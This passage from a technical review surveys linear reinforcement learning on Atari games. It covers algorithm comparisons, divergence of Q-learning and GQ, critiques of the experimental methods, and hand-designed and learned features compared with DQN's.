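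Even simple neural networks ran at only one to three times real time, so each training run would have taken between four days and a month. Defazio and Graepel also tried applying a fixed set of image filters to each screen, which would have kept the method linear, but this was too slow as well.

The number of weights also ruled out some linear methods. Least-squares methods calculate the weights that best fit all the data so far, rather than adjusting them a little after each step. This requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of features. With 34,049 features, the matrix has about 1.2 billion entries and takes up about 9 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. By contrast, Sarsa(λ) changes at most 34,049 weights per step.

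Hardware and software improvements have since removed most of the computational case against networks. *EnvPool* (2022) ran many copies of the Atari game Pong in parallel, which made it possible to train an agent in five minutes on a laptop with a graphics processor (GPU). In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) trained an improved descendant of DQN on 200 million frames in under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. This is more than 4,600 frames a second, about seven times as many as the linear agents processed in 2014. The agent equalled or beat human scores in 52 of 60 games.

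In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on the GPU. In tests on 15 games, their versions ran at a million or more steps a second on one GPU, while the fastest emulator they tested reached at most 360,000 on two 64-core processors. A deep agent can train on 100 million steps of the rewritten games in under an hour. These games closely imitate the originals, and agents learn both at similar rates, but an agent trained on one version can't necessarily play the other.

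The least-squares matrix would now fit comfortably in the 40 gigabytes of memory on that GPU, but a method that updates every entry at every step would still do tens of thousands of times as much computation as Sarsa(λ). Large comparisons also remain slow. Repeating the 2014 study's roughly 1,600 runs with Clark and colleagues' agent, at 12 hours each, would take one desktop PC more than two years.

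The pragmatic reasons have changed much less. Researchers using a linear agent don't have to choose a network architecture, and they have fewer possible causes to investigate when the agent fails. They also have more theory about when it converges. Above all, fixed features allow a clean comparison between algorithms, and faster processors don't change that.

*Swift-Sarsa* (Javed and Sutton, 2025) describes a version of Sarsa(λ) that learns a separate step size for each weight. Javed and Sutton tested it on an artificial task with up to 60,000 binary inputs, of which only two were useful and the rest were noise. The agent came close to the best possible reward over a wide range of settings, although it did worse with more noise. They suggest that the algorithm might rival deep agents on Atari if it had better features, but they did not test this.

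### The six algorithms

All six agents used eligibility traces, which record how recently each feature was active. A feature's trace is 1 while the feature is active and then shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step. Except in GQ, which adds a correction term, the update is

θ ← θ + αδe

where e is the list of traces. The algorithms differ mainly in the error δ. In the table, S and A are the current state and action, S′ and A′ the next ones, R is the reward, and b stands for any available action.

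| Algorithm | Error δ |
|---|---|
| Sarsa | R + γQ(S′,A′) − Q(S,A) |
| Actor-critic | the same, with the critic's estimates |
| ETTR | 1 + Q(S′,A′) − Q(S,A) if there is no reward; −Q(S,A) if there is a positive one |
| GQ | R + γ × (average of Q(S′,b) under the ε-greedy policy) − Q(S,A) |
| Q-learning | R + γ max_b Q(S′,b) − Q(S,A) |
| R-learning | R − ρ + max_b Q(S′,b) − Q(S,A) |

Defazio and Graepel set the discount rate γ to 0.993, so a reward 100 actions away, or about eight seconds of play, counts for half its value. They had varied γ for Sarsa on five games and found that values of 0.9 and below worked badly, as did values above 0.9999. The best value differed considerably from game to game.

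ETTR stands for "expected time to reward". The agent estimates how many steps it will take to reach the next positive reward and tries to minimize that number, ignoring the size of the reward. If 10 points are 5 actions away in one direction and 1,000 points are 8 actions away in the other, an ETTR agent goes for the 10 points. A Sarsa agent would value the larger reward at about 950 and choose that. Defazio and Graepel hoped that ETTR's shorter horizon would make learning easier and more consistent.

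R-learning maximises the average reward per step, without discounting. It estimates this average as ρ and subtracts it from each reward when updating an action's value.

GQ is one of a family of gradient methods designed to remain stable off-policy. It keeps a second set of weights to predict the error from the features, and uses them to correct for the change in the target that semi-gradient updates leave out.

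An actor-critic agent also has two lists of weights, one that the critic uses to estimate values and one that the actor uses to choose actions. The actor usually learns more slowly, so that the critic's estimates have time to settle. But Defazio and Graepel used a non-standard version, in which the actor is ε-greedy and both lists receive the same update δe, multiplied by α for the critic and β for the actor. If both lists start at zero and the step sizes stay constant, the actor's weights are always β/α times the critic's. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change which action has the highest total, so the agent then behaves exactly like Sarsa with step size α, however small β is.

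### Scores

Defazio and Graepel divided each algorithm's average score in a game by Sarsa's and then averaged these ratios over the middle 90% of games. They also counted the games in which one algorithm scored higher than another, leaving out games in which either had failed.

| Algorithm | Relative score | Games in which Sarsa scored higher | Games in which Sarsa scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
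| Sarsa | 1.00 | – | – |
| Actor-critic | 0.99 | 28 | 25 |
| ETTR | 1.03 | 22 | 21 |
| GQ | 0.65 | 49 | 5 |
| Q-learning | 0.82 | 44 | 10 |
| R-learning | 0.96 | 30 | 23 |

Scores varied a lot between trials of the same algorithm, often by 50% in either direction even in fairly stable games. Sarsa's standard deviation between trials was 0.41 in the median game, presumably as a fraction of the average score. With five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the average in such a game is then about ±50%, far too wide to rank algorithms game by game.

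Averaging over many games removes most of this noise. If the errors in different games are independent, a relative score based on about 50 games has an uncertainty of roughly ±0.07. The differences between Sarsa, actor-critic, ETTR and R-learning are within that range, but the gaps of 0.18 for Q-learning and 0.35 for GQ are well outside it.

The game counts support the same conclusion. Two equally good algorithms would split 53 games at least as unevenly as 30 to 23 about 41% of the time, but they would split 54 games at least as unevenly as 44 to 10 less than once in 100,000 trials. The actor-critic agent, which may have been Sarsa under another name, scored 0.99 and split the games 28 to 25, which is also consistent with this conclusion.

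The choice among four of the algorithms made little difference with these features. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the four learn about equally well or the features limited performance too much for a better algorithm to score noticeably higher.

### Runs that diverged

In Defazio and Graepel's experiments, about 40% of the Q-learning runs and 70% of the GQ runs diverged, so divergence was common in practice, at least with their implementation. Theorists had long known that linear Q-learning could diverge, but researchers usually regarded the danger as only theoretical for ε-greedy agents, whose data are nearly on-policy.

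The traces may have contributed. The paper's version of Q-learning spreads each correction back over all recent steps, even if the agent has made a random move in between. Daley (2026) explains in *Gated Q-learning* that this version, known as naive Q(λ), is guaranteed to converge off-policy only if λ is impractically small. Christopher Watkins's original 1989 version resets the traces whenever the agent takes an action other than the one it considers best. This removes the bias but slows learning, because each reset stops the agent from crediting earlier actions.

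Resetting the traces might not have helped much here. With 18 actions and the usual ε of 0.05, an agent picks an action it rates as inferior only about once in 21 steps, and at λ = 0.9 the traces have decayed to about a tenth of their initial size by then. R-learning also takes a maximum over actions and, as described, uses the same traces without resets, yet it did not have the same trouble with divergence, so the traces can't be the whole explanation.

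Large step sizes are another possible cause, as in Lee and Lim's one-state example. Defazio and Graepel don't report the values they used, but they mention a need for large learning rates. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that experiments can't easily show that an algorithm diverges, because it might converge with untried settings. The 40% figure therefore describes these runs and is not a general failure rate for linear Q-learning.

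Liu and colleagues' bound doesn't cover these agents because it requires a softmax policy, which weights actions exponentially. Defazio and Graepel tried such a policy with Sarsa on the game Seaquest. It worked only when its temperature, which sets how random the choices are, was between about 0.8 and 2, and it never matched the best ε-greedy agent. They concluded that the temperature would need to be tuned separately for every game and every agent. Liu and colleagues' adaptive temperature might reduce the need for this tuning.

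GQ's failures were more surprising, because its designers had proved that it converges. But the proof requires a projection step that keeps the weights within bounds, and Defazio and Graepel left it out because the designers had suggested it was unnecessary in practice. Defazio and Graepel consider this omission the likely cause of the failures, perhaps together with sensitivity to the step sizes. The proof also deals with evaluating a fixed policy, whereas these agents kept changing theirs.

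Other gradient methods have done better in a more controlled setting, where the policy was fixed and the algorithms only had to predict, not choose actions. *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (Ghiassian, 2021) compared eleven linear algorithms on predicting whether a simulated car would hit an obstacle. The five gradient methods came in the middle group, behind two "emphatic" methods, which give some updates more weight than others.

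In later linear work on Atari, researchers preferred Sarsa(λ). *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the reason that Sarsa(λ) is probably stable because it is on-policy. With deep networks, Q-learning remained widely used because of DQN's success. Gradient methods remained rare with deep networks until Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) extended them to that setting, using eligibility traces, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*.

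### How fair the comparison was

Defazio and Graepel excluded the diverged runs from their scores. If they didn't replace those runs, the averages for Q-learning are based on about three runs per game and those for GQ on one or two. The relative scores of 0.82 and 0.65 measure how well these algorithms played when they didn't diverge. If a diverged run counted as zero and the failures were spread evenly over the games, Q-learning's score would fall to about 0.49 and GQ's to about 0.20. Someone who can rerun a failed agent may prefer the original scores, but the lower ones are more useful to someone with time for only one run.

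They also excluded cases in which an agent kept scoring zero, mainly in Zaxxon and Montezuma's Revenge. In Zaxxon, this probably favoured the on-policy algorithms. A player dies within ten seconds unless it moves to the centre of the screen, and the off-policy agents did this more consistently, so excluding the failures removes some of the evidence for their advantage.

The test conditions also differed. Sarsa, actor-critic and ETTR continued to make random moves during the 500 test episodes, while Q-learning, GQ and R-learning always took the action with the highest estimated value. This is defensible because it matches the test to the policy whose values the agent has learned, but the scores then reflect the test policy as well as the learning algorithm. When Q-learning stopped making random moves, its scores rose considerably in Seaquest, Assault, Time Pilot and Asterix, and fell sharply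 in Tutankham and Space Invaders. Testing every agent both ways would have separated the two effects.

Defazio and Graepel tested GQ without random moves, as they did the off-policy methods. This was inconsistent, because GQ's target averages over the ε-greedy policy, including its random moves. GQ was therefore learning the values of the policy that the agent followed, as an on-policy method does.

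The ETTR results exclude ten games, including Pong, Boxing, Tennis and Skiing, because positive rewards are not the main incentive in them. Many of these games penalise the player until it reaches a goal, and ETTR ignores penalties because it measures only the time to the next positive reward. Its relative score of 1.03 is a fair comparison with Sarsa on the other 45 games, but it overstates general game-playing ability. Counting the ten excluded games as zeros would lower the score to about 0.84.

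Averaging ratios of scores has two problems of its own. Negative scores can make the worse agent look better. In Pong, every linear agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained lost heavily. One feature set averaged −19.2 and another −19.9, and dividing the second by the first gives 1.04. Noise in the baseline's scores also inflates the average ratio. If a rival always scores 100 while Sarsa, the baseline, scores 50 in one game and 150 in another, the ratios are 2 and 0.67. Their average is 1.33, even though both agents average 100 points. Counting games avoids both problems, so it is the more reliable measure here.

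It is also unclear whether each algorithm received the same amount of tuning. Defazio and Graepel used Sarsa for their experiments with discounting and trace decay, and settings that suit Sarsa may not suit the others. GQ, R-learning and actor-critic each have a second step size to choose. Defazio and Graepel defend their step sizes by noting that in 80% to 85% of the completed runs, the average reward changed by less than 10% between the last two blocks of 500 training episodes. This shows only that learning had levelled off, and they also report that rewards often stopped improving below the best possible level, and at different levels in different trials.

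According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, five runs are almost always too few for strong claims about an algorithm on one task. In one of its examples, DQN fails badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task, so a set of five runs would include no failures 77% of the time. Recent studies often use more runs on fewer games. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, runs each agent 30 times on each of five simplified Atari games. Tuning is still uneven in that study, because the settings for DQN come from earlier work and those for the new algorithms come from experiments on a different set of tasks.

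*True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) used a more thorough design than Defazio and Graepel's linear comparison of the year before, but the computation required limited it to one game, Asterix. It compared three variants of Sarsa(λ) using the full 128-colour Basic features. Each variant was run 400 times with every combination of seven step sizes and six values of λ, for a total of 16,800 runs per variant. At their best settings, the three variants performed about equally well. Each run covered only 20 hours of play, but the same design on all 55 games would have required 924,000 runs per variant.

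## Removing or retraining parts of a deep agent

Defazio and Graepel kept the features fixed and varied the learning algorithm. Other researchers have kept a deep agent's learning algorithm and changed all or part of its network.

### A linear layer in place of DQN's network

In 2015, DeepMind ran the simplest test of this kind by replacing DQN's convolutional network with a single linear layer while keeping the replay memory and the target network. Each action's value was then a weighted sum of the input pixels. Each run lasted 10 million frames, a fifth of DQN's usual training. This count includes only the frames on which the agent chose an action, so the emulator ran for about 40 million. DeepMind tried three learning rates on each of five games, tested the agents every 250,000 frames and reported the best average score.

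Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, gives the rounded scores in slides for a Stanford course, next to those of deep agents that trained for the same time with and without DQN's two additions:

| Game | Linear layer, replay and target network | Deep network, neither | Deep network, target network only | Deep network, replay only | Deep network, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
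| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

With both additions, the deep network scored 3 to 4.5 times as much as the linear layer in River Raid, Space Invaders and Seaquest, 16 times as much in Enduro and about 100 times as much in Breakout.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a linear learner can't recover information that its features leave out. Here, both agents received the same four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values, so missing information was not the difficulty. Size wasn't the main problem either, because with 18 actions the linear layer has about 508,000 weights, almost a third as many as DQN.

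A weighted sum gives each pixel the same effect whatever the rest of the screen shows. If the pixels are grey and a bright object on a black background raises an estimate, a dimmer object in the same place must also raise it, even if the first is a diver to rescue and the second is a shark. Bellemare and colleagues' Basic features avoid this by having a separate weight for each colour in each tile.

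So raw pixels are poor features for linear Q-learning. The test doesn't show how well a linear learner would do with better features, because removing the network took away three things at once: filters that detect the same pattern anywhere on the screen, non-linear combinations of pixels, and feature learning. A designer can build the first two into fixed features.

The linear agent might also have done better with other settings. Apart from the learning rate, it used the settings DeepMind had chosen for DQN in an informal search on five games, including Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

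Even the score of 3 in Breakout does not prove that a linear layer cannot play the game, because such a layer can express a policy of following the ball, which would return many shots. Suppose the weights for moving right, minus those for moving left, increase from left to right where the ball flies and decrease from left to right in the paddle's row. With suitable scaling, moving right then has the higher value exactly when the ball is to the right of the paddle. Q-learning may not find this policy because it updates the weights to fit the values themselves, which depend on whether the ball and the paddle will meet.

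The linear agent beat the deep network alone in three games and roughly tied it in the other two, but it also had a replay memory and a target network, which the deep agent in that comparison lacked, as the labels in lecture slides from Duke (2025) show. Brunskill's remark that using a deep network alone sometimes hurt performance therefore rests on a comparison between agents that differed in training as well as in network. In Breakout, replacing the deep network with a linear function reduces the score from 317 to 3, and so does removing both additions, so we can't divide the credit between them into percentages. DeepMind's test also had no linear agent without the additions, so it doesn't show how much they help a linear learner.

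### Convolutional layers that never learn

We can separate the design of the convolutional layers from what they learn by giving them random weights and never training them. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) did this with DQN's three convolutional layers. Their 3,136 outputs fed two trained layers of 64 units each, followed by separate policy and value outputs. Norton trained the agents with PPO instead of Q-learning. The method was not linear, because the two trained layers could combine the fixed features nonlinearly.

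Norton compared three frozen agents with three fully trained ones in Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. The frozen agents averaged +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7 in 100 test games each, and the fully trained ones averaged +14.4, +20.5 and +20.6. All six trained with sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one. The probability of a repeat rose from 0 to 0.25 as the agent's score improved.

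Random filters can work because they still respond differently to different patterns and preserve roughly where each pattern is. The frozen agents in Pong needed surprisingly few combinations of these responses. Only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the first trained layer were active, and setting those units to zero reduced the score to −21. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 3,136 fixed features and replaces negative results with zero. A second layer with about 50 active units then combined the outputs of the first.

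Norton suggests that the number of active units reflects how complex a game is, since frozen agents used about 20 in Breakout and 42 in Space Invaders. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few runs per game and rough estimates of each game's complexity. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) examines what the count measures, using the same kind of agent in the same three games.

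Agents with frozen layers learned slowly. In Pong, they needed at least 50 million steps before they won more points than they lost. In Breakout, they did not learn at all when trained from the start with sticky actions (a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action), although fully trained agents in a different software package did. Frozen agents that had learned Breakout without sticky actions lost between 41% and 93% of their score when Norton tested them with sticky actions. Random features may therefore be nearly sufficient for Pong and much less useful in a harder game.

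### Refitting DQN's last layer

DQN's last layer is a weighted sum of 512 learned features, so any linear method can train it. Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to combine DQN with the least-squares methods that had been too expensive for Defazio and Graepel. Their agent, Least Squares DQN, repeats the following cycle:

1. It trains the whole network in the usual way for 500,000 steps.
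2. It takes the transitions in the replay memory and collects no extra data.
3. It passes the stored screens through the current network and records the outputs of the last hidden layer. These are the features φ(s,a), arranged in one block per action. Earlier versions of the network would have produced different features, so the agent has to recompute them.
4. It computes the Q-learning target y for each transition.
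5. It calculates the last-layer weights that best fit all the targets at once, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights.
6. It puts the new weights into the network and returns to step 1.

A run of 50 million steps has 100 such cycles. The formula for step 5 is

w = (A + cI)⁻¹(b + c·w_old)

where A is the average of φφᵀ over the stored transitions, b is the average of φy, I is the identity matrix and w_old holds the current weights. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and Levine and colleagues used c = 1. Each action has its own weights, so the fit needs one matrix of 512 by 512 entries per action, or about 262,000 entries, a tiny fraction of what Defazio and Graepel's features would have required.

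The penalty matters most for features that are rarely active. Suppose the current weight on a feature is 2, and the stored data alone would give 10. If the average square of the feature is 4, the new weight is (40 + 2)/5 = 8.4. If the average square is only 0.0001, the new weight is about 2.0008, so a few unusual transitions can't change it much. Such features are common in DQN. At the end of training on Breakout, 96% of its features were zero. With c = 0.0001, one refit in the game Q*bert reduced the average score from 8,156 to 120, even though the features were the same.

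Levine and colleagues tested the method on five games, using both DQN and Double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate values. These are the best average scores during training:

| Game | DQN | DQN with refits | Double DQN | Double DQN with refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401 | 439 | 375 | 398 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 3,361 | 3,155 | 4,401 |
| Asterix | 6,012 | 13,637 | 15,150 | 16,270 |
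| Q*bert | 10,596 | 12,981 | 14,875 | 12,728 |
| Bowling | 42.4 | 75.4 | 70.5 | 80.8 |

The refits raised DQN's scores by 9% to 127%. With Double DQN the gains were smaller, at most 40%, and the score in Q*bert fell by 14%. The scores without refits come from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may be due to software changes or luck. Levine and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence that the learning curves differed in three games. But their test compared average scores along the curves, and successive points on a curve are not independent. The test therefore does not establish how reliably a new run would show the same gain.

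Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of refitting the last layer. Every three million steps of ordinary DQN runs, they refitted the last layer, tested the network in 20 games and then restored the old weights. Here they used LSTD-Q, a least-squares method that solves directly for weights consistent with their own targets. Over 16 such tests with c = 1, the refitted network averaged 279 points in Breakout, compared with 240 for the original weights. In Q*bert the averages were practically the same, at 8,278 and 8,194. A single refit helps a little or not at all, and the larger gains over a whole run probably build up as better estimates lead to better data and better targets.

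Refitting doesn't change what the network can express, so any real gain must come from training. To find its source, Levine and colleagues trained the last layer of a Breakout agent with Adam, a common gradient method, on batches of 32, 512 and 4,096 transitions. Larger batches gave better scores, and the least-squares solution was slightly better than the best of them. DQN uses batches of 32, which are apparently too small for ordinary training to make full use of the features it has learned. The refitted weights were very close to DQN's own, and the best-performing solutions were the closest.

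Linear theory is of limited help here because the features change again as soon as DQN resumes training. Convergence guarantees such as Wang's apply only if the other layers stay frozen. In Asterix, DQN's score collapsed to zero during training. The agent with LSTD-Q refits reached a much higher score but still collapsed, while the agent that fitted fixed Q-learning targets stayed steady.

### Small policies on learned features

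A linear or nearly linear policy can work well on features that a network learns from images. *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* showed this in 2018 with a policy that kept PPO's convolutional layers but replaced the 512 hidden units after them.

*Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced the agent's original policy with a smaller one that combined a linear module and a network of only 8 hidden units, both taking the learned visual features as input. Across 60 Atari games, with three runs of 10 million steps each, the smaller policy performed about as well as the original. The scoring favoured it somewhat, because the paper counts similar results as wins for the smaller policy. The part of the agent that estimated values stayed as large as before.

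In that experiment, rewards still shaped the features. Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018), in *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, learned the features separately, without rewards. Their program keeps a dictionary of partial images, which starts empty. To encode a screen, it finds the dictionary image most similar to the screen, subtracts it, sets any negative pixels to zero, and repeats with what remains. The code is a list of ones and zeros that records which images it used. If too much of a training screen remains at the end, the program adds the remainder to the dictionary. In Q*bert, the first image captured the background and later ones captured lit cubes, the player's character and an enemy.

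A network of 6 to 18 neurons, depending on the game's controls, chose the action from this code. Cuccu and colleagues trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries many sets of weights, plays whole games with each, and shifts the search towards those that score well. No part of the agent estimated values. On a selection of Atari games, they report scores comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of leading methods that used about a hundred times as many neurons.

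The count of neurons leaves out the dictionary, which does much of the processing that a deep network's early layers do. The result therefore supports only the claim that choosing an action can take very little further computation once a program has broken the screen into objects, which is narrower than the title suggests. Random images did not work as a dictionary because every screen of a game is about equally similar to a random image, so the code hardly changed from one screen to the next. Norton's random filters were small and scanned the whole screen, which probably explains why they kept more useful information.

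### Training features to make values linear

DQN learns its features by learning to predict values. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduces MR.Q, an agent that instead learns features by predicting what happens next, in a way that should make values nearly linear in those features.

Let z(s,a) be the list of features that a network computes from a state and an action. In the theory behind MR.Q, the features should predict both the reward and the next features linearly:

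z(s,a)·w_r ≈ reward, and z(s,a)W ≈ z(s′,a′)

Here w_r is a list of weights and W is a matrix. If both predictions are exact on average, the expected reward t steps later is z(s,a)Wᵗw_r. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

Q(s,a) = z(s,a)·(w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …)

The bracketed term is the same for every state and action, as in a linear MDP, so the value is linear in the features. With a single feature equal to 2, w_r = 1, W = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the predicted rewards are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and the value is 2/(1 − 0.45), or about 3.64.

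Fujimoto and colleagues made two changes to this objective to make it practical. First, MR.Q predicts features of the next state alone. The features z(s′,a′) also depend on the agent's next action, so using them as the prediction target would make the target change whenever the policy changed. Second, the network could make its predictions trivially accurate by giving every state the same features, especially when rewards are rare, so MR.Q takes the target from an older copy of the network, as DQN does for values.

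With these changes, exact predictions no longer guarantee that values are linear in the features. MR.Q therefore feeds the features into a non-linear value network, which it trains separately. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it with the same settings on all 118 tasks. On Atari, it beat DQN and PPO but did worse than DreamerV3, which has 40 times as many parameters.

They also measured how much the average score changed when they altered parts of the agent, with five runs of each variant. Four of the variants bear on linearity:

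| Variant | What changed | Gym robots | Control suite, joint data | Control suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value function | A weighted sum replaces the value network | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
| Revert | The same, with both practical changes to the objective undone | −1.47 | −0.72 | −0.52 | −1.69 |
| Non-linear model | Separate networks replace the linear predictors of rewards and next features | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
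| No MR | The features learn from value errors, as in DQN | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |

The columns use different units. In the Gym tasks, 1 is the score of TD3, an established agent for simulated robots. The Atari scale is based on human scores. In the DeepMind Control suite, another set of simulated robot tasks, the highest possible score is 1. "Revert" lost 0.72 there with joint data, so the full agent must have scored between 0.72 and 1. The variant with a linear value function therefore lost between 58% and 81% of the full agent's score.

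That is a large loss for features designed to make values nearly linear. On every benchmark, it was also larger than the loss from dropping the special training objective but keeping the value network. One likely reason is that small prediction errors add up over many steps. Fujimoto and colleagues' bound on the value error contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), like Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's bound for TD(0). MR.Q doesn't train its features on value errors, so training can't correct the features to suit a linear output. In DQN, the output layer is linear from the start, and every update adjusts the features to work with it.

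"Revert" combines three changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of linearity. "Non-linear model" is easy to misread because it changes only how the agent predicts rewards and next features, not the value function. Fujimoto and colleagues take its result as a sign that a nearly linear relationship between the features and value may matter more than extra capacity. But the scores hardly changed, which supports only the weaker conclusion that linear predictors are good enough for training the features.

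### How much of the advantage lies in the features

Most of DQN's advantage over a linear agent comes from its learned features. Replacing them with raw pixels cut scores by a factor of 3 to 100, while improving the weights on the learned features raised scores by a factor of 2.3 at most. These figures come from different experiments and depend on DQN's training procedure, so they are only a rough guide to which matters more.

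An agent can get good features without training the whole network on rewards. Norton's agents did well in Pong with random filters, and Cuccu and colleagues built their dictionary without using the score. But both used a method other than linear Q-learning to learn how to combine the features, and MR.Q's losses show that features that work well with a small network can fail with a weighted sum. A linear learner needs features that already contain the right combinations. None of these experiments both gave a linear learner such features from the start and tuned the settings for it, so they don't show how much of DQN's lead would remain.

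## Building fixed features until a linear learner approaches DQN

For several years, researchers working on Atari games designed better features for Sarsa(λ) without changing the learning algorithm. Once DQN appeared, they could also study its network to find out what their features lacked.

### The first feature sets

Bellemare and colleagues tested five feature sets when they introduced the ALE. The simplest, Basic, records which colours are present in each tile of the screen.

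BASS adds every pair of these features. In Asterix the player's character is green and the objects to collect are red, so it helps to know when a red object is close to the green character. BASS uses 8 colours instead of 128 to keep the number of pairs manageable, at about 1.6 million. Each pair refers to two particular tiles, so the agent has to learn about a red object next to the player separately at each place on the screen.

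DISCO tries to recognise objects. Before the agent starts learning, a program goes through 36,000 sample screens, removes the background and sorts the moving shapes into at most ten classes, such as cars and chickens in Freeway. During play, DISCO looks for members of each class and records their positions, together with the relative position and velocity of each pair of objects from different classes. What the agent learns about one car then applies to all ten cars. But the recognition was unreliable. In Seaquest, the program put the oxygen gauge and an icon for remaining lives in the same class as the fish.

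Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) requires no assumptions about what a screen contains. It compares the screen with 2,000 random patterns, and each result switches on one of 50 features. Screens that look alike tend to switch on the same features.

The fifth set, RAM, uses the bits of the console's memory and all pairs of those bits instead of the screen. These features might seem to have an unfair advantage, because the memory holds the complete state of the game.

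BASS achieved the highest score in 17 of the 55 games, LSH and RAM in 8 each, Basic in 6 and DISCO in 1. Simple baselines that did not learn came first in the other 15. Bellemare and colleagues concluded from the RAM result that the screen contains structure that is hard to extract from the memory bits. DISCO did reasonably well on the five games used for tuning but scored zero in Battle Zone, River Raid and Time Pilot, where Basic averaged well over 1,000 points.

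### Locating the player

In many games, the position of an object matters mainly in relation to the player's character. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, located the character without telling the program what it looks like. They call a pixel contingent if its colour on the next screen depends on the agent's action. The emulator can save and restore a game, so they could try different actions from the same moment and compare the screens that followed.

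They trained a predictor on 200,000 examples per game to recognise contingent regions by the colours of the surrounding pixels. A second program tracked the centre of the region, on the assumption that the character moves smoothly, and assigned the character to one of 100 cells on the screen. The agent had a separate copy of all 28,672 Basic features for each cell, or 2,867,200 features in total. It could then learn that red in a certain tile is dangerous when the character is in a certain cell.

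In 46 games not used for tuning, the larger set did significantly better than Basic in 17 and significantly worse in 7. Side-scrolling and first-person games rarely benefited, because an action in them can change much of the screen. The method also required someone to play each game for at least two minutes to provide varied examples. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* later applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Its actor-critic agent used learned contingency information to explore and scored more than 11,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where Basic had averaged 11.

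DeepMind used both lines of work as linear benchmarks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) compared DQN in seven games with linear agents that used the best ALE features and the contingency features. DQN won Pong by 20 points on average, while the linear agents lost by 19 and 17. In the other six games it scored at least twice as much as either of them, and in Breakout it scored 168 against 5.2 and 6. Two scores in the Sarsa row seem to be mistakes. The 996 for Beam Rider and 271 for Space Invaders match non-learning baselines from Bellemare and colleagues, whose best linear learners scored 929 and 250. The errors slightly raise the linear scores but don't change the outcome.

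### Relative positions

Yitao Liang, Marlos Machado, Erik Talvitie and Michael Bowling examined in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* how much of this gap fixed features could close. They identified three properties of DQN's network, built them into the features one at a time and measured the effect of each, using Sarsa(λ) as the learner throughout.

They started with the convolutional layers, which apply the same filters everywhere on the screen. A network can therefore learn that a projectile just above the player's ship is dangerous without meeting one at every position. In Space Invaders the ship moves along the bottom of the screen, which is 16 tiles wide, so BASS needs 16 separate pairs to cover a projectile one tile above it. Liang and colleagues replaced them with a single feature that is 1 if the pair occurs anywhere:

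φ(k₁, k₂, i, j) = max over all tiles (c, r) of [colour k₁ in tile (c, r)] × [colour k₂ in tile (c + i, r + j)]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Liang and colleagues named the set B-PROS, for Basic Pairwise Relative Offsets in Space. It has about 6.86 million pair features, which cover 31 horizontal offsets, 27 vertical offsets and 128 colours, without duplicates such as "red above yellow" and "yellow below red". The 28,672 Basic features bring the total to 6,885,440. That is far fewer than the 411 million pairs at fixed positions, so they could use the full palette.

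The pair features no longer record where a pair is or how many such pairs there are. The Basic features still record absolute positions, but an agent can't learn that a projectile above the ship is especially dangerous near the left wall.

Liang and colleagues first tested B-PROS under almost the same conditions as the original ALE experiments, with 5,000 training episodes per trial and 24 trials per game. In Pong, Basic had averaged −19.2 and BASS −19.0. B-PROS averaged +4.9, about a 20 to 15 win. In Road Runner, the best earlier average was 68 points, and B-PROS averaged 17,892. It outscored Basic, BASS, DISCO and LSH in 41 of 53 games.

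It also outscored the contingency features in 38 of 49 games with half as many training episodes, but that count is less reliable because several of the contingency scores in the comparison look far too low. In Battle Zone, for instance, the contingency score is 16.2, while random play earned 2,920 in the ALE experiments.

Relative positions are probably not the only reason for the improvement. B-PROS has 16 times as many colours as BASS, and Liang and colleagues used a lower exploration rate (0.01 instead of 0.05) and a lower discount rate (0.99 instead of 0.999). They also tuned these settings on nine games, including Pong, which was not one of the five games used to tune the earlier features. Colour can't explain the result in Pong, because Basic had all 128 colours and still lost heavily. The other changes may account for some of the smaller gains.

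*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) revisits the choice between absolute and relative positions for agents that work with objects.

### Movement

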